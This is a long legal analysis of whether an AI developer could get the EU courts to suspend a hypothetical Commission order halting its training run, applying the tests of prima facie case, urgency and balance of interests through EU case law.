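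The Commission's best reply is to cite *Camera Care* and argue that the Act must imply a power to act before the procedure is complete, because the power to have a model withdrawn would be of little use if the harm could occur first. But in *Ford* (1984) the Court of Justice annulled interim measures because they went beyond what the Commission could have ordered in its final decision. Under that limit, the ban on supply is easier to defend than the halt to training, because Article 93 covers restricting and withdrawing a model but does not mention training. The Commission could classify a halt to training as risk mitigation, but it would then need a formal evaluation before ordering the halt.

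Danger does not give an authority a power it otherwise lacks. In 2000 the Commission ordered the withdrawal of several appetite suppressants, and the Court of First Instance annulled its decisions two years later. The Commission asked for that judgment to be suspended pending its appeal, but the Court of Justice refused because the Commission had not shown urgency (*Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH and Others*, 2003). Later that year the Court confirmed the annulment because the power to withdraw these medicines belonged to the member states.

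This plea would almost certainly pass the first test against the stop on training. It would probably also pass against the ban on supply, because the validity of Article 5(3) is a new and difficult question. But the plea would be less likely to succeed at judgment against the ban than against the stop on training.

### The right to be heard

In the hypothetical case, the Commission served the order without hearing the developer first. The European Union's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) gives providers of general-purpose models the rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance regulation, with the necessary adaptations. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and inform the company of its remedies. Before acting, it must also give the company an appropriate period of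 at least 10 working days to be heard.

The authority may skip the prior hearing if urgency makes it impossible. The urgency must stem from health, safety or another public interest that the relevant legislation protects. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. At this later hearing, a developer may persuade the Commission to shorten the halt before any judge has ruled.

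The Commission would rely on the exception, which covers reasons such as a credible risk of serious cyberattacks. Much would depend on when the AI Office received the test results. If it had had them for a month, it could have held the normal hearing, or at least asked for a written reply within two days. If it received them the day before the order, its position would be much stronger. Even then, it would have to explain why it could not wait another 10 working days to halt a model that was not on the market. A convincing answer might be that staff were already using an early version, or that intruders were trying to steal the weights.

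The Commission might argue that Article 94 protects only providers and that a developer with an unreleased model is not yet one. That argument would undermine its own order, because its powers under Article 93 also apply only to providers. In any case, the developer has a general right to be heard, which the Court of Justice described in the Amazon case as covering any procedure that may lead an EU institution to adopt a decision "perceptibly affecting a person's interests".

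A missing hearing leads to annulment only if it could have affected the outcome, but this threshold is low. The Vice-President set aside the suspension originally granted to Amazon because the Commission had not been given a chance to answer one of Amazon's submissions, and he needed only to find that its answer might have changed the outcome. The developer should therefore tell the judge exactly what it would have said, for example that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. The plea would probably pass if the Commission had held the test results for more than a few days, but would be doubtful if the danger had only just emerged.

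### Inadequate reasons and weak evidence

Article 296 TFEU requires the Commission to give reasons, so that the developer can decide whether to sue and the court can review the decision. A clear but mistaken explanation satisfies this duty, because a plea of inadequate reasoning concerns only whether the explanation is sufficient. The Commission would reply, usually successfully, that an urgent order can be short when the company knows the background, and that a full account of the tests might help attackers. The plea becomes serious if the order relies on tests that the developer has never seen, or explains why releasing the model is dangerous but not why training must stop. The Commission cannot normally supply missing reasons later in court.

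The developer would also challenge the tests themselves, perhaps by arguing that the testers gave the model unrealistic help or that models already on sale can carry out the same attacks. In the main action, judges would review the Commission's complex technical assessments only for manifest errors. Since *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, however, this review has included checking whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the conclusions. Under *IMS Health*, the developer needs to show only serious grounds for doubt at the interim stage.

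The precautionary principle gives the Commission a better defence. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld an export ban on British beef during the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis. It held that the institutions may act against a risk to human health before it is fully clear how real and serious the risk is. On this view, disagreement among experts can justify a halt. But an authority may not act on conjecture. In *Pfizer* (2002), a case about an antibiotic in animal feed, the Court of First Instance required a scientific assessment of the risk.

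It is unclear how far the precautionary principle covers AI. Judges have applied it to health, safety and the environment, but a halt aimed at cyberattacks would protect computer systems first and people only indirectly. A judge might extend the principle to such a halt if the tests involved hospitals or power grids. Even then, the principle could not replace the provisional finding of infringement that Article 5(3) requires, and a developer can build a dangerous model without breaking any of the Act's rules.

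The plea challenging the science would be borderline if a competent laboratory had run and documented the tests, but much stronger if the Commission had relied on a single unrepeated result. The President might not address it, because the plea about lack of power is enough to meet the first test.

### Disproportion and the freedom to conduct a business

The freedom to conduct a business includes the right to use one's own economic, technical and financial resources freely, as the General Court noted in the Amazon judgment. Stopping a training run plainly interferes with that right. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, the interference must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the freedom and be proportionate to a legitimate aim.

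The Commission would rely on the General Court's reasons for eventually ruling against Amazon. The court held that lawmakers have broad discretion when they make complex political and economic choices, so only a manifestly inappropriate measure is unlawful. Identifying milder measures was not enough for Amazon to win. The court added that consumer protection can justify even substantial economic losses. Preventing serious cyberattacks is surely no less important. The Commission could also point out that the halt lasts only 90 days, affects one run and leaves the older models on sale.

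But Amazon was challenging a law that Parliament and the Council had passed, and it did not dispute that its duties had a legal basis. A developer would dispute the legal basis of the halt. It could also argue that the Commission does not have a legislature's discretion when it applies Article 93 to one company, because the article permits only what is "necessary and appropriate". The developer could point to its fallback offer to train only on isolated machines and share every test result. An order that did not explain why these conditions would be inadequate would be vulnerable.

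Both pleas would probably pass this test against the stop on training. They would be weaker against the ban on supply, which is less severe while the model is unfinished. In 2024 the Vice-President relied on the lack of clear precedents, but the 2025 judgment now provides one, so the developer would have to focus on how its case differs from Amazon's.

### When an unusually strong case relaxes the other tests

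A strong case that the halt is unlawful can also help the applicant meet the other conditions, urgency and the balance of interests. In the *IMS Health* appeal, the Court of Justice confirmed that a judge may consider the strength of the pleas when assessing both. In *Interim Relief Before the EU Courts*, Barbier de La Serre (2013), a former head of office to the General Court's President, cites other orders that support this but finds that judges usually examine urgency in isolation. He calculates that about 83% of dismissals in competition cases from mid-1999 to January 2013 rested on lack of urgency, with no analysis of the balance of interests. He argues that serious harm that is difficult but not impossible to repair should suffice if the decision may well be unlawful and the balance favours the applicant.

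In public procurement, a particularly serious prima facie case can remove the need to prove irreparable harm. This exception comes from *Vanbreda*, a case about insurance for the EU institutions' buildings. The Commission awarded the contract to the broker Marsh in January 2014 and signed it on 27 February. Vanbreda, a rival broker whose bid had been rejected, applied for suspension on 28 March. In December the President of the General Court suspended the award, although Vanbreda had proved serious but not irreparable harm. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2014), the President treated the urgency condition as met because the illegality was sufficiently manifest and serious.

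The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court of 23 April 2015* (2015) accepted the principle but limited it. The Vice-President based the exception on the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter. The exception normally ends once the authority has signed the contract, provided that the authority first observed a 10-day standstill period and the bidder knew enough to apply during that period. Vanbreda had applied a month after the signature, so it lost its suspension.

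Article 47 protects developers as well as bidders, but the Vice-President also relied on a procurement directive for the exception and its time limit. That directive requires interim remedies before the contract is signed and balances the interests of the losing bidder, the authority and the winner. Neither the AI Act nor Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 contains a comparable scheme. Delaying an insurance contract also rarely endangers anyone, so a judge would probably be reluctant to extend *Vanbreda* to a safety measure.

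The developer would do better to rely on the *IMS Health* appeal and ask the judge to give more weight to the harm it would suffer because the legal basis for stopping training is so weak. The exception for acts that lack even the appearance of legality would probably not help it, because the Commission could point to Article 5(3), which remains in force unless a court annuls it. That exception would matter if the Commission ordered the developer to stop training without citing any legal basis.

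## The second test: serious and irreparable harm to the developer

Even if the legal basis for halting training is weak, the halt stays in force unless the developer also proves urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm if it had to wait for judgment in the main action. A developer would mainly lose time and money, and the EU courts in Luxembourg usually treat such losses as recoverable.

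### What the developer has to prove

The developer must show harm to itself. It could not rely on harm to hospitals waiting for its new model, or on Europe's need for home-grown AI, although a judge might consider such interests under the third test. Public bodies have more latitude to rely on harm to others. In February 2025 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice suspended a judgment that would have made the Commission reveal who had negotiated its vaccine contracts. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), the negotiators were the people at risk of serious harm.

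The harm must also result from the halt. If customers left because the test results alarmed them, they might have left without any halt. If the developer saved its weights only once a week and lost six days of training in the halt, a judge could blame the developer's carelessness for the loss. Judges also ask whether the applicant used the other remedies open to it. A developer would weaken its case by skipping the hearing that the Commission must offer after an urgent order, where it could have asked for milder terms.

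The developer must prove that the harm is sufficiently probable, not merely speculative, but does not have to prove that it is certain. Buchanan's case note *(Re)evolution of the Test of Urgency for Interim Relief* (2011) recalls *Du Pont*, a dispute over a fungicide that the Commission had approved for only 18 months. The Commission argued that the harm was not imminent because it might extend the approval, but the President rejected this. By the same logic, the chance that the Commission might lift a halt early would not make the developer's harm hypothetical.

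Judges measure the seriousness of the harm against the size of the company, so a small loss may not be serious even if it is permanent. Harm is irreparable if a later judgment, with damages if necessary, could not put the company back where it was, so even a large loss can be reparable.

Finally, the harm must arise before judgment in the main action. A 90-day halt would certainly end before then, but that alone would probably not make the lost days irreparable. A judge would ask what lasting damage those days cause and whether the developer could catch up afterwards.

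### Why lost money rarely counts

Financial harm is normally reparable because a company that wins its main action can sue the EU for damages under Articles 268 and 340 TFEU. The President of the General Court (2025) applied this rule again when he dismissed Spain's application about coach services.

The rule seems harsh, since many companies that win an annulment would receive no damages. The Court of Justice considered this objection in *Euroalliages* (2001), a dispute over anti-dumping duties. It held that uncertainty about whether a damages claim would succeed does not in itself make a loss irreparable. Otherwise almost any company could call its losses irreparable, and suspension would no longer be exceptional. A developer with a good case on legality but a poor claim for damages would therefore bear the loss itself.

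Judges make an exception where the company might not survive until judgment, because damages paid two years later are of little use to a bankrupt company. The applicant has to show that the contested act would endanger its financial viability, which requires much more than one quarter of poor results.

Judges may also accept a substantial loss of market share as serious and irreparable harm, taking into account the company's size and turnover, but the loss must be hard to reverse. In the pesticide cases, they required applicants to show that structural or legal obstacles would prevent them from winning back a significant part of the market. A company that could recover its customers through advertising or lower prices does not qualify, even if doing so would be expensive.

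Financial harm can also be irreparable if nobody could quantify it even after it happened. In *Pilkington* (2013), the Commission wanted to publish a fuller version of its decision on a car glass cartel, and a glassmaker objected that it contained business secrets. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice accepted that the harm would depend on who read the secrets and how they used them, which no one could establish afterwards.

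Disclosure also helps to explain why Facebook and Amazon could establish urgency. A halt order does not require disclosure, so the developer would have to rely mainly on threats to its survival or market share.

### Why the whole group's wealth counts

Judges consider the finances of the applicant's corporate group as well as its own. They assume that a parent company and its subsidiary have the same interest in the subsidiary's survival, and that the parent can lend the subsidiary money until judgment.

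Several pesticide makers failed under this rule in December 2007, when they tried to suspend Commission decisions against their products. The President found that their losses were less than 1% of the turnover of their worldwide groups and therefore not serious, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2007). The companies had also not proved that the harm was irreparable. One of them, Cheminova, appealed and lost.

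The rule has a weakness, because a parent company may have no duty to rescue a subsidiary and may prefer to close it. The subsidiary's employees, lenders and minority shareholders would then bear a loss that the group could have afforded. But if judges ignored the group's resources, any large company could create urgency by placing a project in a subsidiary with little money.

AI developers do not always have a parent company. Many raise money from venture capital funds, and some have a large technology company as a minority investor that also supplies their computing power. Judges have applied the rule mainly to companies linked by shareholdings. A fund with a 15% stake has such a link, but it does not control the developer and may owe its own investors a duty not to put in more money. The Commission would argue that a company able to raise billions in one year can raise a bridging loan,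 so the developer should expect to explain why its backers will not help.

### ByteDance's claim of "existential" harm

ByteDance's application for suspension, which failed in 2024, is the closest guide to how these rules would apply to a developer, because the company also argued that an EU decision would leave it behind in a fast-moving market. The Commission designated ByteDance as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act on 5 September 2023, and the resulting obligations were to apply from 6 March 2024. ByteDance brought its main action on 16 November 2023 and applied for suspension of some of the obligations four days later. It also asked for a provisional suspension in case the President could not rule before 6 March.

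The EU General Court's *Order of the President of the General Court* (2024) deals only with urgency. The President ruled on 9 February, 81 days after the application, without a hearing.

ByteDance alleged, among other harms, a loss of confidentiality. Article 15 of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to give the Commission an audited description of how it profiles consumers, and to publish an overview. ByteDance said complying would reveal TikTok's strategy to competitors, and that people might abuse information about its trust and safety models.

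The President found no real risk of this. Only the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, the EU body of privacy regulators, would receive the full description, and their staff must keep such information secret. ByteDance would write the public overview itself and could leave out business secrets. If the Commission later demanded more detail, ByteDance could challenge that decision separately. The company had also not explained in concrete terms what its confidential information was, what it was worth or why it would help competitors, some of which had to make the same disclosure.

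ByteDance's other argument was about a new service, unnamed in the published order, that it wanted to build on what it knew about TikTok's users. Article 5(2) of the Act forbids a gatekeeper to combine personal data from different services, or reuse it across them, unless users consent. ByteDance said this could cause "existential" harm because TikTok's user base was its only way into the market and established rivals would take that market before judgment.

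The President called this harm purely hypothetical. ByteDance had not shown that Article 5(2) would apply to its plans. It had assumed that most users would refuse consent, but had no evidence of how they would behave. It had also assumed that the new service depended on the data, although the service might face obstacles unrelated to regulation.

He added that the harm was in any case financial. ByteDance had supplied "practically no figures, from accounts or otherwise". It had not shown that it would be unable to make up the delay later, or that rivals would irreversibly take the whole market first. Its claim that nobody could quantify the loss did not fit the estimate it had submitted. The Act also allows the Commission to suspend an obligation that endangers the economic viability of a gatekeeper's EU operations, but ByteDance had never asked for this.

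Hurley (2024), in *TikTok and the Digital Markets Act*, concludes that applicants must plead precisely and bring evidence of irreparable damage. Hurley is right, but even with full accounts, ByteDance would have had to explain why damages could not compensate a group of its size.

A halted developer would have an advantage over ByteDance in court, because the harm to it would already have begun. It could show the judge the date its training run stopped and invoices for the computers involved. This would weaken the objection that the harm is hypothetical, at least for the immediate costs. The objections that the harm is financial and that the developer can catch up later would be as strong as they were against ByteDance.

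The President also noted that the court had already agreed to expedite ByteDance's main action, which left less time for rivals to take the market. Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules that TikTok is ‘gatekeeper’ for purposes of DMA* dates the judgment to 17 July 2024, little more than four months after the obligations began to apply. A developer that successfully requests the expedited procedure may therefore weaken its argument that it cannot wait, though this would matter mainly if the halt were indefinite.

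### Napropamide and a more flexible approach

An earlier case about a weedkiller went better for the applicant. In November 2008 the Commission decided not to approve napropamide and to withdraw the authorisations of products containing it. The President suspended the decision on 28 April 2009, even though the manufacturer, United Phosphorus, belonged to a large chemicals group and its application therefore looked weak under the approach of December 2007.

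The President kept to the usual rules. According to the headnotes in the Court of First Instance of the European Communities' *Orders (Information) nº T-95/09 of Court of First Instance* (2009), the order covers the burden of proof for financial loss and whether later compensation could repair it. But he refused to decide seriousness by a mechanical comparison with turnover, and also considered the state of the group during the financial crisis.

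It also mattered that the Commission might soon approve napropamide after all, because United Phosphorus had resubmitted it under an accelerated procedure. If the product left the market and returned a year later, competitors would have taken its customers in the meantime for no good reason. Buchanan concludes that judges should not apply the urgency test "rigidly and mechanically", but should consider the progress of the resubmission and ask what is reasonable. The case came back before the President twice in 2010, and the Commission adopted a directive approving napropamide on 30 November that year.

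A developer could use *United Phosphorus* in two ways. It could argue that a loss below 1% of group turnover is not automatically minor, for instance if the halted model was meant to replace the company's main product. It could also argue that the Commission was likely to lift the halt soon. If the developer had removed the dangerous capability by day 20 and the AI Office had scheduled new tests for day 40, a judge might see less reason to let the company permanently lose a customer over a restriction that was likely to end soon.

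The comparison is imperfect because napropamide was already on the market, with customers whom competitors could take, whereas the developer has not yet released its model. Buchanan also calls napropamide "innocuous" in the paper's subtitle. The judge would find it harder to be flexible about a model that might carry out cyberattacks, even though danger is formally part of the third test.

### How judges now assess seriousness

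*Alhares*, a recent procurement dispute, shows that the strict approach still applies. Alhares for Security Services and Occupational Safety, a company in Tripoli, tried to stop the EU's border assistance mission in Libya from concluding a public contract. The EU General Court's *Order of the President of the General Court of 6 December 2024* (2024) dismissed the application. According to the official summary, an applicant that pleads financial harm must give "a true overall picture" of its finances, supported by detailed documents. Neither losing the chance to win a contract nor damage to the company's reputation counted as irreparable.

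Alhares appealed. The order of the Vice-President of the European Court of Justice in *Alhares for Security Services and Occupational Safety v EUBAM Libya* (9 April 2025) concerns the criteria for urgency and the concept of serious harm. Whether harm is serious is therefore partly a question of law. If the President compared a developer's losses with the turnover of an investor that did not control it, the developer could argue on appeal that this was the wrong comparison.

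The two parts of the test also require different evidence. A start-up can prove that a loss is serious by comparing it with annual revenue, but the comparison does not show that the loss is permanent. If a large group permanently loses one customer, the loss may still be too small to count as serious.

### The harms a halted developer would plead

Large companies facing orders from regulators tend to plead disruption in broad terms. When TikTok challenged a data protection order in Ireland in 2025, it said compliance would cost "billions", force it to reorganise its workforce and irreversibly disrupt its business, according to a commentary from the legal research service Casemine. A judge in Luxembourg would treat the first two as costs and ask for proof of the third, so the developer would do better to plead each harm separately.

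**Idle computing capacity.** Chips cost money even when idle. If a large developer rented 100,000 chips at an assumed price of EUR 2 per chip per hour, 90 days of idleness would cost it EUR 432 million. For a group with an annual turnover of EUR 50 billion, that is about 0.9% of turnover, which would not have been serious on the approach of December 2007. A start-up with annual revenue of EUR 20 million that rented 4,000 chips at the same price would lose about EUR 17 million and could easily prove that the loss was serious.

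Even so, the loss would be financial, and it could be much smaller in practice. The hypothetical order stops one training run, so the developer could use the chips to serve customers of its older models or train a different model. It might also be able to sublet them. Although this harm is the easiest to prove, it is therefore the least likely to satisfy the test, unless the bills would bankrupt the company.

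**A spoiled training run.** Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training, and the order allows the developer to keep them. It could usually restart from the last copy and lose only the work done since, so its argument is weaker than if the halt destroyed months of work. The remaining harm might include the cost of reassembling the computers, or a contract for them that expired during the halt. An engineer would need to explain why this run could not resume, and the Commission would ask why the developer had not planned for an interruption. An instruction to delete the weights would be very different, because a judgment could not restore the lost training. Even then, the Commission might argue that the developer could pay to train the model again.

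**Departing staff.** Researchers may leave for a company that is allowed to build what they want to work on. The loss of an experienced team is hard to value in money, so the developer has some basis for invoking the exception for unquantifiable harm. But resignations have many causes, so the developer would need to name the employees, produce evidence of competing job offers, and explain why higher pay or another project would not keep them. It would also have to show why replacements could not do the job. A general fear that staff will lose patience within 90 days would get the same answer as ByteDance's prediction about user consent.

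**Lost customers.** The developer's older models would stay on sale, so it would normally lose only expected sales of an unfinished model. Judges would call that a lost opportunity, much as in *Alhares*. The developer's case would be stronger if a customer had contracted for delivery on a fixed date and had the right to cancel. It would be stronger still if that customer was about to choose one supplier for several years, because the developer could not compete for the work again until that contract ended. Otherwise, the developer could try to win the customer back when training resumed.

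The developer's best argument is probably that rivals abroad would move ahead during the halt. An EU halt that binds one company does not stop its competitors in the United States or China, and no court can give the developer back the 90 days. Published measurements of how fast AI is progressing would help it show that 90 days is a long time in the industry. But it would still have to connect the lost time to a loss of market share, and explain why its next model could not win that share back. The Commission could answer that rapid change also helps companies that have fallen behind, because customers reconsider their choice whenever a better model appears.

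Judges look at the overall situation, but five weakly documented losses do not add up to one irreparable loss. A developer with 25 pages should choose the one or two harms it can prove and use the others to show how the halt leads to those main harms. For example, the departure of engineers might explain why the company could not meet a delivery date even if it resumed training on day 91.

### A rich developer and a small start-up

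The same 90-day order would put two developers in very different positions. A developer that belongs to a global technology group, or that has several years' spending in the bank, could not plausibly claim that a three-month stop to one run would ruin it. It would have to rely on market share, and the judge would measure the damage against the whole group. It would need:

- consolidated accounts for the group, including the revenue that depended on the halted model;
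- market share figures from an independent source, preferably with evidence of what happened after earlier delays;
- contracts or tender rules showing that customers who left would be tied to a competitor for years;
- an economist's report on why the company could not recover those customers with a later model.

Internal documents from before the halt would be especially useful, because the company did not write them for the court. But if they show that its board had already accepted a three-month delay for commercial reasons, the application could fail.

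A small European start-up could instead argue that it would not survive. Suppose it has EUR 12 million in cash and spends EUR 4 million a month, mostly on computers that it must pay for whether it uses them or not. Its investors have promised another EUR 60 million once the model passes an agreed performance test, but only if it does so within four months. If training stops for 90 days, the company misses that date and runs out of money at about the time the halt ends. Damages would arrive much too late. This harm falls within an established exception, and the halt would be its direct cause. The start-up would need:

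- recent accounts, bank statements and a weekly cash forecast, with and without the halt;
- its computing contracts, with proof that it could not cancel them, pause payment or sublet the capacity;
- the signed investment agreement, and a statement from the investors that they would not extend the deadline;
- evidence of its attempts to borrow, and of why its existing shareholders could not or would not provide more.

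The third item is the easiest to challenge. Investors want the halt suspended, so they have a reason to tell the judge that they will withdraw. The Commission would ask why they would abandon a promising company because of a three-month delay for which the company was not responsible. A bank's written refusal, or an investor's earlier withdrawal from a similar company, would be more convincing than a letter written for the case.

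The start-up would therefore have a realistic chance of showing urgency if it submitted the necessary evidence, while the rich developer would very probably fail. This makes interim relief harder to get for companies at the frontier of AI, because the developers able to afford the largest training runs are usually the least likely to be ruined by a pause. The Commission also has a reason to be careful about lengthening a halt, since six months might threaten a company that could survive three.

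### Turning the Meta decision against the Commission

A developer with strong finances would look for evidence that losing time in AI markets does permanent damage. The Commission itself supplied some in its June 2026 order against Meta, which rests on the view that the Commission's normal procedure can be too slow for such markets.

On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface through which businesses connect to WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026 only its own assistant, Meta AI, remained. In March Meta offered to readmit competitors for a fee. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the fee was so high that competitors could not operate sustainably and were still excluded in practice.

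On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms. It found that Meta had, at first sight, abused a dominant position, and that there was an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission closes its investigation, but no later than June 2029. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

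In the press release, Ribera said that competition in rapidly evolving markets "can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". In her remarks, she added that AI markets were developing "exceptionally fast", that companies might have to leave the market, and that the market could have tipped by the time the investigation ended. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

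In August 2026, Meta appealed to the General Court against the EU's interim antitrust order on WhatsApp. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) describes the case as a test of the Commission's rare use of interim measures. There is no public sign that Meta also asked for the order to be suspended. Slaughter and May, which is advising Meta, has announced only the appeal.

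Meta would have had difficulty obtaining interim relief. It had to comply by mid-June, so a request filed with its appeal in August would have come about two months after that deadline, and the delay would have counted against it. Its most obvious loss, the fee income from competing assistants, was also small for a group of its size, and Meta could calculate it from their use of the interface. Meta could still apply while its main action is pending, but each month of compliance makes urgency harder to prove.

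A halted developer would quote Ribera's words back to the Commission. It would argue that if competitors can lose their place in an AI market before the Commission finishes an investigation, it can lose its own place before the General Court finishes a case. The Commission could hardly deny that AI markets move fast or that early losses may be hard to reverse. In *ByteDance*, the President treated the claim that a market would tip as a mere assertion. The developer could now answer that part of the ruling by annexing a published decision in which the Commission treats this danger as real in a neighbouring market.

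But the Meta decision concerned harm to competition, specifically whether consumers would still have a choice of AI assistants if one dominant company excluded all the others. Losing a single assistant would not necessarily harm competition if enough others remained. On an application for suspension, the judge asks whether one company will suffer, regardless of whether the market stays competitive. Evidence that AI markets can tip therefore does not prove that they will tip against the developer seeking suspension.

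The time periods also differ. The Commission was worried about an exclusion that might have lasted for years while it investigated, whereas a 90-day halt would leave the developer's older models available throughout. The Commission could consistently say that three years may be fatal to competitors but three months are not.

The start-up could make better use of the decision than the rich developer. Ribera was concerned about companies that might have to leave the market, and she mentioned small assistants such as Luzia and Poke alongside ChatGPT. A start-up that had documented its approaching insolvency could say that it too might have to leave. A large developer with a strong existing product looks more like Meta than like the companies the Commission was protecting. It could cite the decision as background, but it would still need its own sales figures, which a judge would probably give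 much more weight than a general statement about the market.

### Google's application over search data

Google, unlike Meta, has said that it applied for interim relief. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted two measures requiring the company to share search data and to open its Android operating system to rival AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Google went to the General Court on 29 September. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) summarises Google's objections that Android is already open to other services and that the rules on search data lack adequate safeguards and do not ensure that users know and consent.

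Google also asked the court for interim measures over search data, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A Google spokesperson said such measures were for cases with a risk of serious harm, and that sharing the data endangered European users' privacy. The Commission replied that its decision contains safeguards for personal data. No ruling on the application was public by early December 2026.

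Google's public argument does not fit the test well, because the privacy at stake belongs to its users. To prove harm to itself, Google would have to add, for example, that users would stop trusting its search engine or that competitors would learn secrets from the data. Its case is clearly stronger than a halted developer's in one respect, because a judgment in its favour could not reliably undo the disclosure once a competitor had copied the data.

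The spokesperson tied the request to Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, the provision on search data, and did not mention Android. If Google did leave Android out, that would make sense, because opening an operating system mainly takes engineering time and lets competitors gain ground, and a company of Google's size would struggle to argue that either loss was irreparable. A rich developer whose training run had stopped for 90 days would plead similar losses.

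## The third test: weighing the developer's harm against the danger the halt addresses

A start-up that proves it will run out of money before the halt ends has still not won its suspension. The judge also weighs the balance of interests, comparing the harm the halt would do if it stayed in force with the harm that might follow if it did not. The Court of Justice's 2024 order in the Amazon case reduces this to two questions:

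- If the halt stays in force and the developer later wins the main action, could annulment reverse the situation that the halt has created?
- If the judge suspends the halt and the developer later loses, would the suspension have kept the halt from achieving its purpose?

If a halt lasts 90 days, annulling it after day 90 could not return the lost days, which favours suspension. But suspending it until judgment would wipe out whatever remained of the halt, which favours keeping it in force. Whichever side wins at the interim stage therefore gets most of what it wanted from the main action. The Court accepts that interim rulings usually have some permanent effects and tells the judge to weigh the risks of each outcome, which in practice means deciding which loss would be worse.

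Under the third test, the court also considers harm to people outside the case. In *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023), the order that first suspended Amazon's duty to publish its advertising register, the President of the General Court deferred considering harm to independent sellers on the site until this stage. A developer could therefore cite harm to customers waiting for its model, and the Commission could cite harm to anyone a cyberattack might hurt.

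### Health against commercial loss

The leading case is the Court of Justice's *United Kingdom v Commission* (1996), about the ban on British beef exports. On 20 March 1996 an independent committee advising the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. The committee had no direct evidence of a link with BSE in cattle, but thought exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. A week later the Commission banned the United Kingdom from exporting live cattle, beef and many products made from cattle to any country.

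The British government asked for suspension, and 13 judges heard the application. The EU's veterinary committee had concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passed to humans. The judges said transmission to humans was nevertheless no longer a theoretical hypothesis. They also doubted the existing safeguards. Some farmers had kept using suspect feed for at least five years after Britain banned it in 1988, and in September 1995 48% of slaughterhouses were not fully complying with their legal duties.

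Britain's exports in this sector had been worth more than ECU 840 million in 1995 (the ECU was the euro's predecessor), and the government said the crisis threatened some 55,000 jobs immediately. The judges accepted that the damage was severe and might be partly irreparable, but they were not convinced that the ban had caused it, because news of the disease had already frightened customers away. They held that the ban should stay even if Britain had fully proved its harm, because the disease had no cure and a later judgment in the Commission's favour could not help anyone who had caught it in the meantime.

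Britain argued that the directives behind the ban covered only trade within the Community, so the Commission could not ban exports to the rest of the world. The judges found that this raised complex legal questions that needed detailed analysis, which is normally enough for a prima facie case, but they still kept the worldwide ban in force. This part of the order should worry a developer whose best argument is that the Commission had no power to stop training.

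The evidence of danger was weaker in *Pfizer*. In December 1998 the Council banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, pass to people and make related human medicines useless. Nobody had proved such a link when the Council acted, according to a Times Higher Education summary of the later judgment. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk.

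The President of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the ban in June 1999. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (1999), he found it "not impossible" that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to humans, and the consequences would be very serious if they did. Protecting public health therefore had to take precedence over the companies' losses. The headnotes of the companion order, the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (1999), also rely on the precautionary principle. Pfizer appealed, and the President of the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal that November.

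A low probability can therefore be enough if the possible harm is grave and permanent. The Commission would have to show a plausible route from the training run to a cyberattack, but not that an attack was likely. In both health cases the institutions could describe such a route, from feed to cattle to people in one and from antibiotics to resistant bacteria in the other.

The health rule can also favour suspension. In the Court of First Instance's *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), France challenged new EU rules that relaxed the measures against BSE-like diseases in sheep and goats, and the judge suspended the relaxation. A government that thought the Commission had lifted an AI halt too early could cite this case when asking for the halt to continue until judgment.

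### From public health to public security

The hypothetical halt concerns cyberattacks, so the Commission would also need precedent on public security. The best recent example concerns the ban on RT France's broadcasts. According to a court press release reproduced in IEU Monitoring's *Military operation in Ukraine* (2022), the Council accused Russia of spreading propaganda that seriously distorted the facts and targeted civil society in the EU.

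On 30 March 2022, the President refused to suspend the ban (Cabrera Blázquez, 2022, *European Court of Justice rejects RT France's urgent application*). He gave more weight to protecting the EU's public order and security from a campaign that supported the invasion of Ukraine than to RT France's interest in broadcasting. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the channel could seek compensation if it won its main action. The President also relied on the court's decision to expedite that action. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) describes the judgment as the first by the Grand Chamber, the court's 15-judge formation, under the expedited procedure. It came four days before the ban was originally due to end.

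*RT France* helps the Commission because it shows that the priority for public interests extends beyond health. It does not settle the matter for AI, because the Council was responding to a war and acting in foreign policy, where judges allow it wide discretion. The broadcasts were also already on air, whereas a halt to training would address a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. The Commission would therefore need to explain how the danger could arise before the final judgment.

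### When the health argument fails

*Du Pont* shows that citing health does not always decide the balance. The Commission had approved Du Pont's fungicide flusilazole for only 18 months, instead of the usual ten years, and only for certain crops. In July 2007 the President of the Court of First Instance suspended those restrictions. According to AgriBusiness Global's *EU: DuPont Wins Flusilazole Case*, this left the approval with no limit on its duration or on the crops. The article also reports Du Pont's complaint that the EU had given no valid reasons for the restrictions.

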